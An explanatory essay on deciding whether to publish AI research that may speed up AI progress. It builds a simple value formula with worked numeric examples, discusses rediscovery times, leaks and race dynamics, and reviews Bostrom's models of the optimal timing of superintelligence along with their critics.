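# Deciding Whether to Publish AI Research When Faster AI Progress May Be Good or Bad

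## The decision and its parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have a strong tradition of publishing openly, and it has been getting stronger at the field's main conferences. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 56,800 papers from five of these conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers offering both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Openness lets other people check a result, build on it and use it for free. It also means that a method for making AI systems more capable reaches every developer at about the same time, so more powerful systems may arrive sooner.

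People disagree about whether more capable AI systems should arrive sooner. Some look forward to earlier medical and economic gains, while others want more time to make the systems safe and prepare institutions. The dispute now affects companies' schedules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Someone deciding whether to publish a finding that would speed up AI in general faces a small version of the same question.

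### Acceleration and misuse

Acceleration means that AI systems reach a given level of general capability earlier than they otherwise would. Misuse is narrower. It means that someone uses a finding for a particular harmful act, such as running a scam or breaking into a network.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a well-known case of concern about possible misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes how some researchers supported the decision, while prominent others called it futile or a way to create hype. Both sides were arguing about what people might do with that one model.

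Anthropic has given a different reason for not publishing. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, for instance by making language models more efficient. The company said it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. The worry is that ordinary developers would use the findings as intended, and that more capable AI would come a little earlier as a result.

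Much of the literature on publication deals only with misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and note that security is one consideration among many. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns that kind of question into a formula for the value of releasing a finished model. The formula adds up the benefits of release over time, then subtracts the harm and a one-off penalty for losses that nobody can undo once copies are circulating. Harm depends on opportunistic misuse and on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do. The formula doesn't account for when the next generation of AI arrives, so it cannot settle a case like Anthropic's.

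A deeper difference is that people rarely doubt that misuse is bad, but acceleration could be good or bad. With fraud, for example, the argument is over how much of it a paper would enable and how well defenders could respond. The sign of acceleration is positive if the earlier arrival of more capable AI is good on balance, and negative if it is bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", which *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) applies to AI research, means a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A recipe for fraud fits this definition. A finding that only accelerates AI fits it if the sign is negative, but if the sign is positive, keeping the finding secret does harm.

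An author also usually can't avoid the problem by publishing research only for its good uses. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that basic AI research is typically not specific to an application. If it succeeds, it yields methods that work across a very wide range of tasks.

### Degrees of publication

In practice, there are many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and notes that even the most open AI labs could go further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could follow the research conversations.

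Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sort the options by content, timing and distribution. An author can release a system that anyone can run, or the source code, or only a paper, with more or less detail. The release can come at once, on a fixed later date, or after some outside event such as another group publishing the same thing; it can also wait on a review every couple of months. And it can go to the public, to people who apply for access, or to a circle of trusted groups. For most purposes five positions are enough to keep in mind:

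- a full paper with code
- a paper without the details needed to reproduce the result easily
- publication after a delay
- sharing with a chosen group
- nothing at all

Withholding a finding means keeping it from the public, either permanently or for a time, or sharing it only with a chosen group.

None of this would break with custom. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or labs always publish a runnable system, and that many leave out models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. Their reasons are often practical or commercial. Delays are also fairly common. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and required researchers to obtain several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding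 Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a remark by a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the lab releasing "the transformer papers" today. The transformer is the network design behind modern language models, and its publication is perhaps the clearest example of one that sped up the whole field.

DeepMind's reported motive, though, was to protect its competitive edge, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the policy for other reasons. A lab that embargoes a paper but keeps using the finding slows its rivals without slowing its own work.

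Withholding enough to prevent misuse may not be enough to prevent acceleration. Holding back a runnable tool can stop an unskilled fraudster who could never build one. But a well-staffed AI lab may need only the idea, in which case a paper without code speeds up AI progress nearly as much as a paper with code.

### Bostrom's two questions

To judge whether openness is desirable, Bostrom asks whether it speeds up AI development and deployment, and whether faster progress is desirable. Separating these questions helps because people who disagree about a paper often disagree about only one of them. If openness hardly speeds up progress, the second question has little bearing on whether to publish.

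His answer to the first question depends on who is being open. A general rule that pushed all developers towards openness could slow progress, since firms that cannot profit from their ideas have less reason to pay for research. It could also speed progress by reducing duplicated work and the cost of getting round other people's patents, so he finds the net effect ambiguous. When a single developer chooses to be more open, other developers' incentives stay mostly intact, and he thinks it plausible that progress speeds up, especially where the research is theoretical or improves a process. But he also cites an economic model in which one philanthropic open project crowds out enough private research to lower growth.

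*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) extends the general-rule case with a model in which all labs publish their capability findings completely and at once. Because all labs then work from one shared frontier, none can get ahead by doing more research, and each takes account of the whole danger its research adds, so research effort falls. In a version with three labs, ending only the contest between them leaves a research share of 0.33%, while full openness can lower it to 0.06%. But a publication lag or any research kept private restores part of the contest. We can infer little from this result about one team with one paper when other labs keep secrets. That team is in Bostrom's single-developer case, where publishing plausibly speeds up progress.

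His answer to the second question depends on the time horizon. He expects faster progress to be good on balance in the short and medium term, mainly by extrapolating from past technology and economic growth. For the long term he lists three effects. The benefits of very advanced AI would come sooner, which matters a lot if one prioritises people now alive, who are dying at a rate of almost 1% a year. The world would have less time to prepare, especially to work out how to make such systems do what their designers intend. And advanced AI might arrive early enough to prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He concludes that faster progress looks positive for goals that strongly favour existing people and uncertain for goals that weigh all generations equally.

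Faster AI could also speed up the safety work meant to keep pace with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) acknowledges this possibility but warns of net harm if safeguards are harder to accelerate than capabilities.

### A formula

The two questions translate into a short sum:

**net value of publishing = B + s × v**

B is the direct benefit, the good a paper does other than through acceleration. The paper may help safety researchers, serve users, or inform the public. The speed-up, s, is how many days sooner AI progress comes if the paper is published than if its authors withhold it and others may rediscover the finding. The speed-up is the answer to Bostrom's first question, and the value of one day of acceleration, v, is the answer to his second. The sign of acceleration is the sign of v. The value of withholding the paper is set at zero.

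Harms that don't result from acceleration, such as misuse, have to be subtracted from B. So does the harm from a tighter race: if every developer has the same methods, a leader can no longer pause for safety work without risking its lead. This worried Bostrom more than speed did. He expected a marginal increase in openness to change the pace of AI only modestly, which is a claim about s, not v.

All the terms need a common unit, and the value of one day of preparation time now is a convenient one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that preparation time is valuable because when development speeds up, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, and researchers get less safety work done before the next level arrives. If v is −1, a day of acceleration does as much net harm as losing one day of preparation. The formula also assumes that each day is worth the same, which is reasonable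 for a speed-up of days or weeks but much less so for one of several years.

People often make this trade-off in words. The forum discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* is about research into how neural networks work inside, which could help make them both safer and more capable. One participant quotes the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models. With v at −1, that means B is above about 180. Others reply that people soon use each gain in understanding to build a better network. One argues that understanding a network helps people control it roughly as much as it helps them improve it. If so, B and s rise together, and an author cannot count on finding a paper with high B and low s.

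### A worked example

Suppose a team has a finding with a direct benefit of B = 4 and a speed-up of s = 10 days. Suppose also that v, the value of each day of acceleration, is either +0.8 (the good case) or −1 (the bad case). These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them. Justifying a value for v is a large, separate subject.

| | Direct benefit | Effect of acceleration | Value of publishing | Value of withholding |
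|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good case (v = +0.8) | 4 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Bad case (v = −1) | 4 | 10 × (−1) = −10 | −6 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the good case. The expected value of publishing, which is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 12p − 6(1 − p), or 18p − 6. This is zero when p = 1/3, so publishing has a higher expected value than withholding only when p is greater than 1/3.

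The bad case is slightly worse per day than the good case is good, which alone would put the break-even point at about 0.56. The direct benefit of 4 lowers it to one third, because the team gets that benefit whichever way v turns out.

The team does not always need to know the sign of v. If B were above 10, publishing would be better than not publishing even in the bad case. The same would be true if B stayed at 4 and the speed-up were under four days. With the current numbers, though, the team needs to know something about p.

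### What "sign unknown" can mean

Many researchers would say they don't know whether faster AI progress is good. That can describe at least three states of mind.

One researcher may have weighed the gains and losses and concluded that they nearly cancel. Her best estimate of v is, say, −0.1, and she doesn't expect it to be far wrong. Publishing is then worth 4 − 1 = 3.

A colleague may think that acceleration matters a great deal but not know whether it is good or bad. He gives the good case a probability of one half. His average for v is also −0.1, and the expected value of publishing is again 3. But he expects the actual outcome to be either 12 or −6, so he would learn a lot from evidence about which case is true, while she would learn almost nothing from it.

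Someone else may decline to name any probability because the evidence doesn't support one figure over another. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we must always judge one outcome more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely, or may sometimes answer "none of the above". A contributor to the forum discussion *I can't conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns 'cancel out'* similarly argues that being clueless about a question is different from having a 50% credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability), because a clueless person's credence is too indeterminate to yield an expected value. In the example, such a person might consider values of p both above and below one third reasonable, so 18p − 6 would be positive for some of them and negative for others.

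Asking someone for p, and then how they arrived at it, is a quick way to find out which state they are in. "Fifty-fifty" can be a considered judgement or just the answer of someone pressed for a figure they don't believe they have.

There are four main rules for deciding under this kind of doubt: publish by default, withhold by default, treat the question as unanswerable, or wait and keep the choice open. Much of the disagreement between people who accept that there is a usable probability is about its size and the sizes of B and s. The rules differ mainly in what to do when no probability is justified.

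## Estimating how much a paper would speed up progress

To estimate a speed-up like the ten days in the worked example, an author has to consider who would use the finding, how much it would help them, how soon they would discover it on their own, and how much would leak even without publication. Rough guesses at each of these are more useful than a single guess at the total, because other people can see which guess they disagree with.

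### Building up the ten days

Suppose the team has found a way to tell, from small, cheap training runs, which design changes will improve a large model. Only adoption by developers near the frontier counts toward s, since a hobbyist who uses the method doesn't bring the next level of capability any closer. Say the labs that would adopt it produce 80% of frontier progress, and wasting fewer experiments lets them make the same progress in 5% less time. The field as a whole then saves about 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, of the time.

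The team guesses that other labs would hit on the method after 300 days on average. But people talk and change jobs, so the team also allows a one-in-three chance that the method leaks and reaches the other labs after 150 days. The average wait is then 2/3 × 300 + 1/3 × 150 = 250 days, which gives:

**s = 4% × 250 days = 10 days**

If the team publishes, the field takes 240 days to make the progress that would otherwise have taken 250. After that, the other labs have the method either way, so the field stays only ten days ahead of where it would have been without the paper.

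The wait also limits how large s can be. Even if the paper is never published, once others rediscover the finding, the field will have everything it would have had on publication day. So if others would find something in three weeks, publishing it cannot bring progress forward by more than three weeks, however brilliant it is.

Many findings, such as a trick that cuts the computing needed for a training run by 10%, give a one-off gain rather than a lasting saving of time. One commenter on the forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* suggests asking how long the rest of the field would have taken to make an equal gain. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At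 that rate, a 10% saving equals about five weeks of algorithmic progress. Developers have also been increasing the computing they use for training about fivefold a year. If that growth is included, the saving equals about two weeks of overall progress.

Such a trick could speed up progress by at most two weeks. If others find the same saving a year later, AI systems that would have arrived during that year arrive up to two weeks early. Later systems arrive when they would have anyway, unless the earlier ones helped to build them.

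### How long others take to find it

The wait is the hardest input to guess. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. In the example, the speed-up is 2 days if the wait is 50 days, and 50 days if the wait is 1,250 days.

The history of science gives some reason to expect rediscovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for papers that had displaced the same earlier work, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both did when they recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s. Among 12,564 influential and disruptive papers from 1900 to 2020, they found that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples. Some breakthroughs had far more counterparts than most, however, so the average is a poor guide to any one finding. Two papers can also displace the same work without making the same discovery, and the measure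 doesn't show how many months apart they appeared.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. It searched for them at ICLR, one of AI's main conferences, from 2017 to 2025. Filtering reduced 483,809 pairs of papers to 162 candidates, of which only four were on the same topic. This is evidence against assuming that a rival is always a few weeks behind, but the search probably undercounts simultaneous discoveries, because a team that sees its result in someone else's paper often drops the project or changes the angle instead of publishing a matching paper.

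Another approach measures how fast developers match each other's finished models. *How far behind are open models* compares closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each of 17 benchmarks, it measures the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open one doing so. The gap was about 8–10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones, where developers can more easily train for the test. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its overall index. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities.

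Lower-ranked models are also catching up with the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

These lags are a useful check on a guess of several years, but they measure how long followers take to copy a whole model, which requires computing power and data as well as ideas. That makes them too long as an estimate for a single idea. They can also be too short, because followers read the leaders' papers and train on the leaders' outputs. Followers get no such help with a finding that its authors neither publish nor use in a product.

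### What gets out without a paper

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, shows how much rivals' progress can depend on what they can see. Buck Shlegeris says in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing a version in September 2024. According to *How far behind are open models*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that passed several of the same benchmark scores, only 4.3 months later. OpenAI had not published its training method, but other developers had learned that the approach worked and could study a system that used it.

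Showing that something can be done may therefore cause much of the speed-up. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a forum post on AI acceleration, cite a claim by the open research group EleutherAI that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was done the moment the paper came out. Nobody can have measured that figure, but the claim is a good reason for an author to estimate s separately for a full paper, a paper without the method, and a bare announcement of the result.

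Insights can leak even when a lab publishes nothing. The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that staff who let things slip in conversation or at conferences were a major risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call, whereas a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to leak.

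Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the big companies, guesses that a frontier company's private information would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The figure could be different for a rival engineer, because Shlegeris is well connected and is asking about information that helps with safety. Still, his guess suggests that secrets at these companies often give a lead of months. He expects the lead to grow if one company pulls far ahead and no longer needs to release its models quickly.

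### When AI agents do the rediscovering

AI agents that can do research should shorten the wait before someone else finds a paper's results. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took three papers that ICLR had selected for talks and gave six agents each paper's research question and experimental materials, but not its results. Working together without internet access or human help, the agents recovered an average of 62.7% of the findings, ranging from 41.9% for a paper on how networks store information over time to 75.8% for one on planning in game-playing networks.

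The agents might have remembered the papers from training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered only about 14% to 21% on average, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the agents' success. On two further questions, the agents' results closely matched those in papers that human researchers released after the models' training data ended. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

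Du and Chung's agents had a large advantage because someone had already chosen a good question for them. When the agents chose their own directions, one of the planning paper's authors gave 75% of the proposals that fell outside that paper a score of 1 or 2 out of 5. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by AI with papers that humans published in 2026. The proposals came fairly close to the human papers on problems and motivations, but tended not to match them when they committed to a particular mechanism. There are exceptions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a human researcher independently pursued and published one of the more creative ideas from The AI Scientist, an automated system.

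An author can estimate how much a paper would speed up progress by asking which part of the finding was hard. If other researchers were already asking the question and the work was mostly running experiments, a rival with enough AI agents may reach the same result within weeks without the paper. If the hard part was thinking of the question or the mechanism, others could still take a long time to reach the result on their own, but reading the title and abstract might be enough to get them there quickly.

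A shorter wait makes s smaller in calendar days, but not necessarily less important. Shlegeris points out that two months of information would cover far more progress if AI research itself sped up. Two days in such a period could matter more than ten days now, and v would have to reflect that.

### One developer and a general rule

The ten-day example fits Bostrom's view that marginal increases in openness have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. One reason he gives, for the short term, is that so much is already in the public domain. But he was writing in 2017, when Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Leading labs now hold more back, so a frontier finding made public today may add more than it would have then.

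The estimate above also assumes that other labs spend as much on research whether or not the team publishes. That is reasonable for one paper but not for a rule that makes everyone publish, since such a rule could give firms less reason to fund research. Bostrom notes that some incentives would survive. Copying takes time, so an inventor keeps a short head start, and firms need research staff just to understand what others have found. Researchers also want a public reputation, which gives companies a reason to let them publish. Still, multiplying one paper's s by the number of papers would not give the effect of a general rule.

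*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) studied competitions with both an open phase, in which entrants could see the best solutions so far, and a closed phase. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same length of time. That is good evidence that seeing the best solutions helps people improve on them. But many of the records may have been small steps, and a contest with a set prize doesn't capture the loss of incentive that makes the effect of openness ambiguous in Bostrom's general case.

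### Interpretability papers and the H3 case

The forum discussion of interpretability mentioned earlier began with a post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. They propose deciding whether to publish a result by comparing how easily it advances alignment (work to make AI systems do what people intend) with how much it could advance capabilities. They would first share work with a few trusted people if it could advance capabilities a lot, and otherwise publish it widely.

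They list three ways an interpretability result could lead to more capable AI. It might improve a model directly, though they had not seen this happen. It might give someone else the idea for a better design, or become a tool that lets developers test changes faster. They consider foundational insights the riskiest, and think another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk.

In terms of the formula, they compare B with s and assume that v is negative. Someone who thinks faster AI is good would have no reason to hold back a result for helping capabilities too much.

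The H3 architecture, which researchers described in December 2022, helped prompt the post. A transformer compares each piece of a text with every other piece, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaces these comparisons with a "state space model", whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length, so it could handle much longer texts. Its designers drew on Anthropic's interpretability work on induction heads, parts of a transformer that detect a repeated pattern and copy what came next. A later design, Hyena, built on H3.

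Hyena gave people who had worried about interpretability in theory a concrete example. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post praised Anthropic's work on transformers but, citing Hyena, expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". Others answered that, as far as they knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Most clever changes to network design stop helping once developers scale them up. This is only limited reassurance, because if nearly all such ideas fail, we learn little from one more failure, and a rare success could have a very large effect. Hobbhahn and Chan also suggest that interpretability may have added little to capabilities only because it is not yet good enough to be useful for anything.

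The broader idea of replacing some attention with something that needs less compute has since been used in prominent models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) surveys new designs and includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 under a heading about the continuation of "hybrid attention". That doesn't show that H3 influenced Qwen's designers, or that H3 depended on the induction heads work. H3 takes its name from HiPPO, an earlier method in the same line of research, so people were already working on state space models. The speed-up from Anthropic's paper is only the difference it made to that work, which may be a small fraction of what H3 contributed.

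Contributors to the post disagreed about how far along such a chain an author should look. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but he found indirect effects too hard to track and worrying about them paralysing. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ideally have a large interpretability community that shares results freely among its members and keeps them from everyone else.

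### Small speed-ups and "someone else will publish it"

The table below keeps everything in the worked example fixed except the wait.

| Average wait | Speed-up (s) | Publishing, good case | Publishing, bad case | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 2 days | 5.6 | 2 | none: publishing is better either way |
| 250 days | 10 days | 12 | −6 | 0.33 |
| 1,250 days | 50 days | 44 | −46 | 0.51 |

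The table holds the direct benefit, B, at 4 however soon others would rediscover the finding, which makes quick rediscovery appear to settle the matter in favour of publishing. But if others would soon publish the same finding, they would also soon supply much of the benefit. Suppose B shrinks in proportion to the wait, from 4 to 0.8. Publishing with a 50-day wait is then worth 2.4 in the good case and −1.2 in the bad one. Both values are a fifth of what they were with a 250-day wait, so the team has less to gain or lose. The break-even probability is still one third, so the team needs to know just as much about whether acceleration is good or bad.

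If s is instead small because frontier labs have little use for the finding, as might be true of a method for explaining a model's mistakes to its users, then rediscovery doesn't matter. B can stay at 4, and publishing is better in both cases.

People who say that someone else will publish a result anyway often mean that it will happen eventually, but estimating the speedup requires estimating when. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, has argued that it would have become increasingly inevitable that others would develop it. He also expects safety research to account for only a small part of capability progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. A rough keyword count by Hobbhahn and Räuker supports his point that few people do safety research, with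 about 1% of AI papers in 2021 on safety. But the average effect of safety research can be a misleading guide to a particular paper, because a few findings have most of the effect.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that researchers pick up obvious ideas quickly only when many of them are competing, and that there was little such competition before ChatGPT. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning), which a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it spread. The post also warns that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher dismissed their own.

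Its other argument, that a small early push compounds into a large one, doesn't work for the exponential growth it assumes. A commenter points out that if capability doubles at a steady rate, a sudden doubling brings every later level forward by one doubling time, whether the jump happens early or late. Early pushes might matter more under some other growth patterns.

An author who argues that others would soon rediscover a result should at least be able to name the group that is close and estimate when it would get there. Even insiders can get this wrong. Shlegeris has heard that while OpenAI was keeping quiet about the reasoning method behind o1, it mistakenly assumed that the other companies already knew about it.

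## Judging whether faster progress would be better or worse

After estimating s, the team still needs to estimate v, or at least its sign. Most arguments about v build on one of the three long-term effects Bostrom describes: earlier benefits, less time to prepare, and the prevention of other catastrophes.

### Why it matters who counts

People alive today can die before the benefits of advanced AI arrive. A delay doesn't deprive future generations in this way, and if the benefits last for thousands of generations, starting a year later reduces the total very little. Getting the benefits sooner therefore matters mainly to someone who gives existing people priority or, as Bostrom adds, discounts the future heavily.

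Less time to prepare is bad on either view. Institutions and international coordination can also improve with more time. Bostrom adds that safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. He finds it harder to say how an earlier arrival of advanced AI would affect politics, since that depends on how the world changes over several decades.

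The third effect matters only if advanced AI would reduce the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom thinks this may depend on whether one authority can coordinate the world afterwards or many rival powers remain.

If all generations count equally, getting the benefits earlier matters little. The other two effects work against each other, and nobody has a good estimate of either, which is why Bostrom's conclusion was positive for existing people but uncertain for all generations.

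### Speed and the closeness of the race

Bostrom worried more about a closer race between labs than about faster progress, and a finding can cause either one without the other. A finding that only the leading lab can use makes AI arrive sooner and widens that lab's lead. Publishing what the leading lab already knows helps other labs catch up, though it may hardly advance the frontier.

A developer with a large lead can adopt safety measures that reduce performance and still stay ahead. Bostrom gives the example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If a rival is close behind, a developer that slows down this much may lose its lead to someone less careful. Bostrom also sees an advantage in a close race, because it makes one small group less likely to monopolise the benefits.

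Someone who objects to publishing a paper because rivals would get it is worried that the race will become closer, so saying that the paper speeds up progress by only two days doesn't address the objection.

### Launching now or never

Nine years later, Bostrom quantified the case for existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never.

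Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. That gives an average remaining life of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%.

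The threshold is so high because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He added that people who care about equal outcomes may judge the killing differently from the risk.

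### Waiting for safer AI

In his next model, Bostrom lets the developer choose a launch date. Safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths.

His formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to:

**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)**

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. The table gives the threshold for three rates of safety progress, with the best delay for three levels of initial risk.

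| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

There is little point in waiting for safety work if it barely helps, and a few years are enough if it helps a lot. The longest delays make sense when safety work helps moderately or when the initial risk is very high.

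In this model, an earlier arrival of superintelligence is good for existing people if the risk on arrival would otherwise be below the threshold, and bad if it would be above it. Two people who agree that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year will therefore disagree about the sign of v if one expects a risk on arrival of 10% and the other expects 30%.

The model's death rate is too high for judging short delays. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. He uses 2.5% because that rate, held constant, gives people an average of 40 years left to live, but in reality most of those deaths come late in life. If the rate is 0.8% and risk still falls by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 19% to about 6%. The case for haste is therefore weaker than it appears in his table when the delay is only a few years.

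Some of Bostrom's results also depend heavily on other assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay returns to zero, and if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, it becomes 4.4 years. The results vary much less when safety progress is faster. When the risk falls by 50% a year, the same four versions give delays of 3.2 to 3.9 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

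### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's most useful model for someone with a paper to publish has two stages. In the first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is not yet ready to deploy, so safety researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety progress in the second stage to be very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year, before returns diminish.

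In many of his scenarios, the best plan for people alive today is to pause for a few months or years once AGI is ready. In some, it is also best to speed up the first stage, so that the period of rapid safety progress comes sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The same paper could therefore have a positive v if published today and a negative v if published during the final stage. But this depends on developers pausing, and publication makes a pause harder by tightening the race. Anyone who cites this model in favour of publishing should subtract that harm from B.

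### What Bostrom's models leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's models measure the length and quality of life and mostly leave out what people want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom doesn't discuss.

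Bostrom says he is leaving future generations aside. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for haste while still being able to disown the conclusion.

Bostrom has answered similar objections from forum readers. He wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical view and so worth working out separately. He notes that people who want long lives for their children have a reason to favour delay, while people who want the same for their parents have a reason to favour haste. On consent, he compares the choice to surgery, where the patient makes the final decision but someone else can still help by analysing the trade-offs. He planned a second analysis that included future generations but set it aside because the paper was already long.

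These replies defend the exercise, but its results are still just as sensitive to the assumption. One forum reader reran the model with a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year. People who care only about themselves launch after 8 months and can expect to live 1,120 years. If they are willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they wait 11 years, when the risk has fallen from about 19% to 6%, and can still expect to live about 1,000 years. Even modest concern for future people can turn a short delay into a long one.

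The models also leave out futures worse than death. One forum commenter worries that a powerful few could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. Another asks how likely ordinary medical research is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests what happens if death rates fall sharply before launch and finds that this favors longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

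### Models of growth and catastrophe

Bostrom cites several earlier models that are not limited to the people now alive. In Binder's 2021 model, waiting reduces the one-off risk from superintelligence but leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes. In that model, delay is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage improvement in safety exceeds the yearly risk of another catastrophe.

This is close to Bostrom's rule, except that his model counts every death before the launch as a harm of waiting, while Binder's counts only catastrophes. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and safety work again cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the threshold for launching is about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. The best delay from an initial risk of 20% is then 29 years instead of 8 months. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows how two people can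 agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about the sign of v.

The economist Charles Jones compares catastrophic risk with the value of economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them, while extra years of life remain valuable. In his 2016 model, if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, it can be best to restrain growth or direct more innovation towards safety.

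In Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value quickly, the planner should stop early. But if AI also reduces deaths from ordinary causes, the planner should tolerate much more risk.

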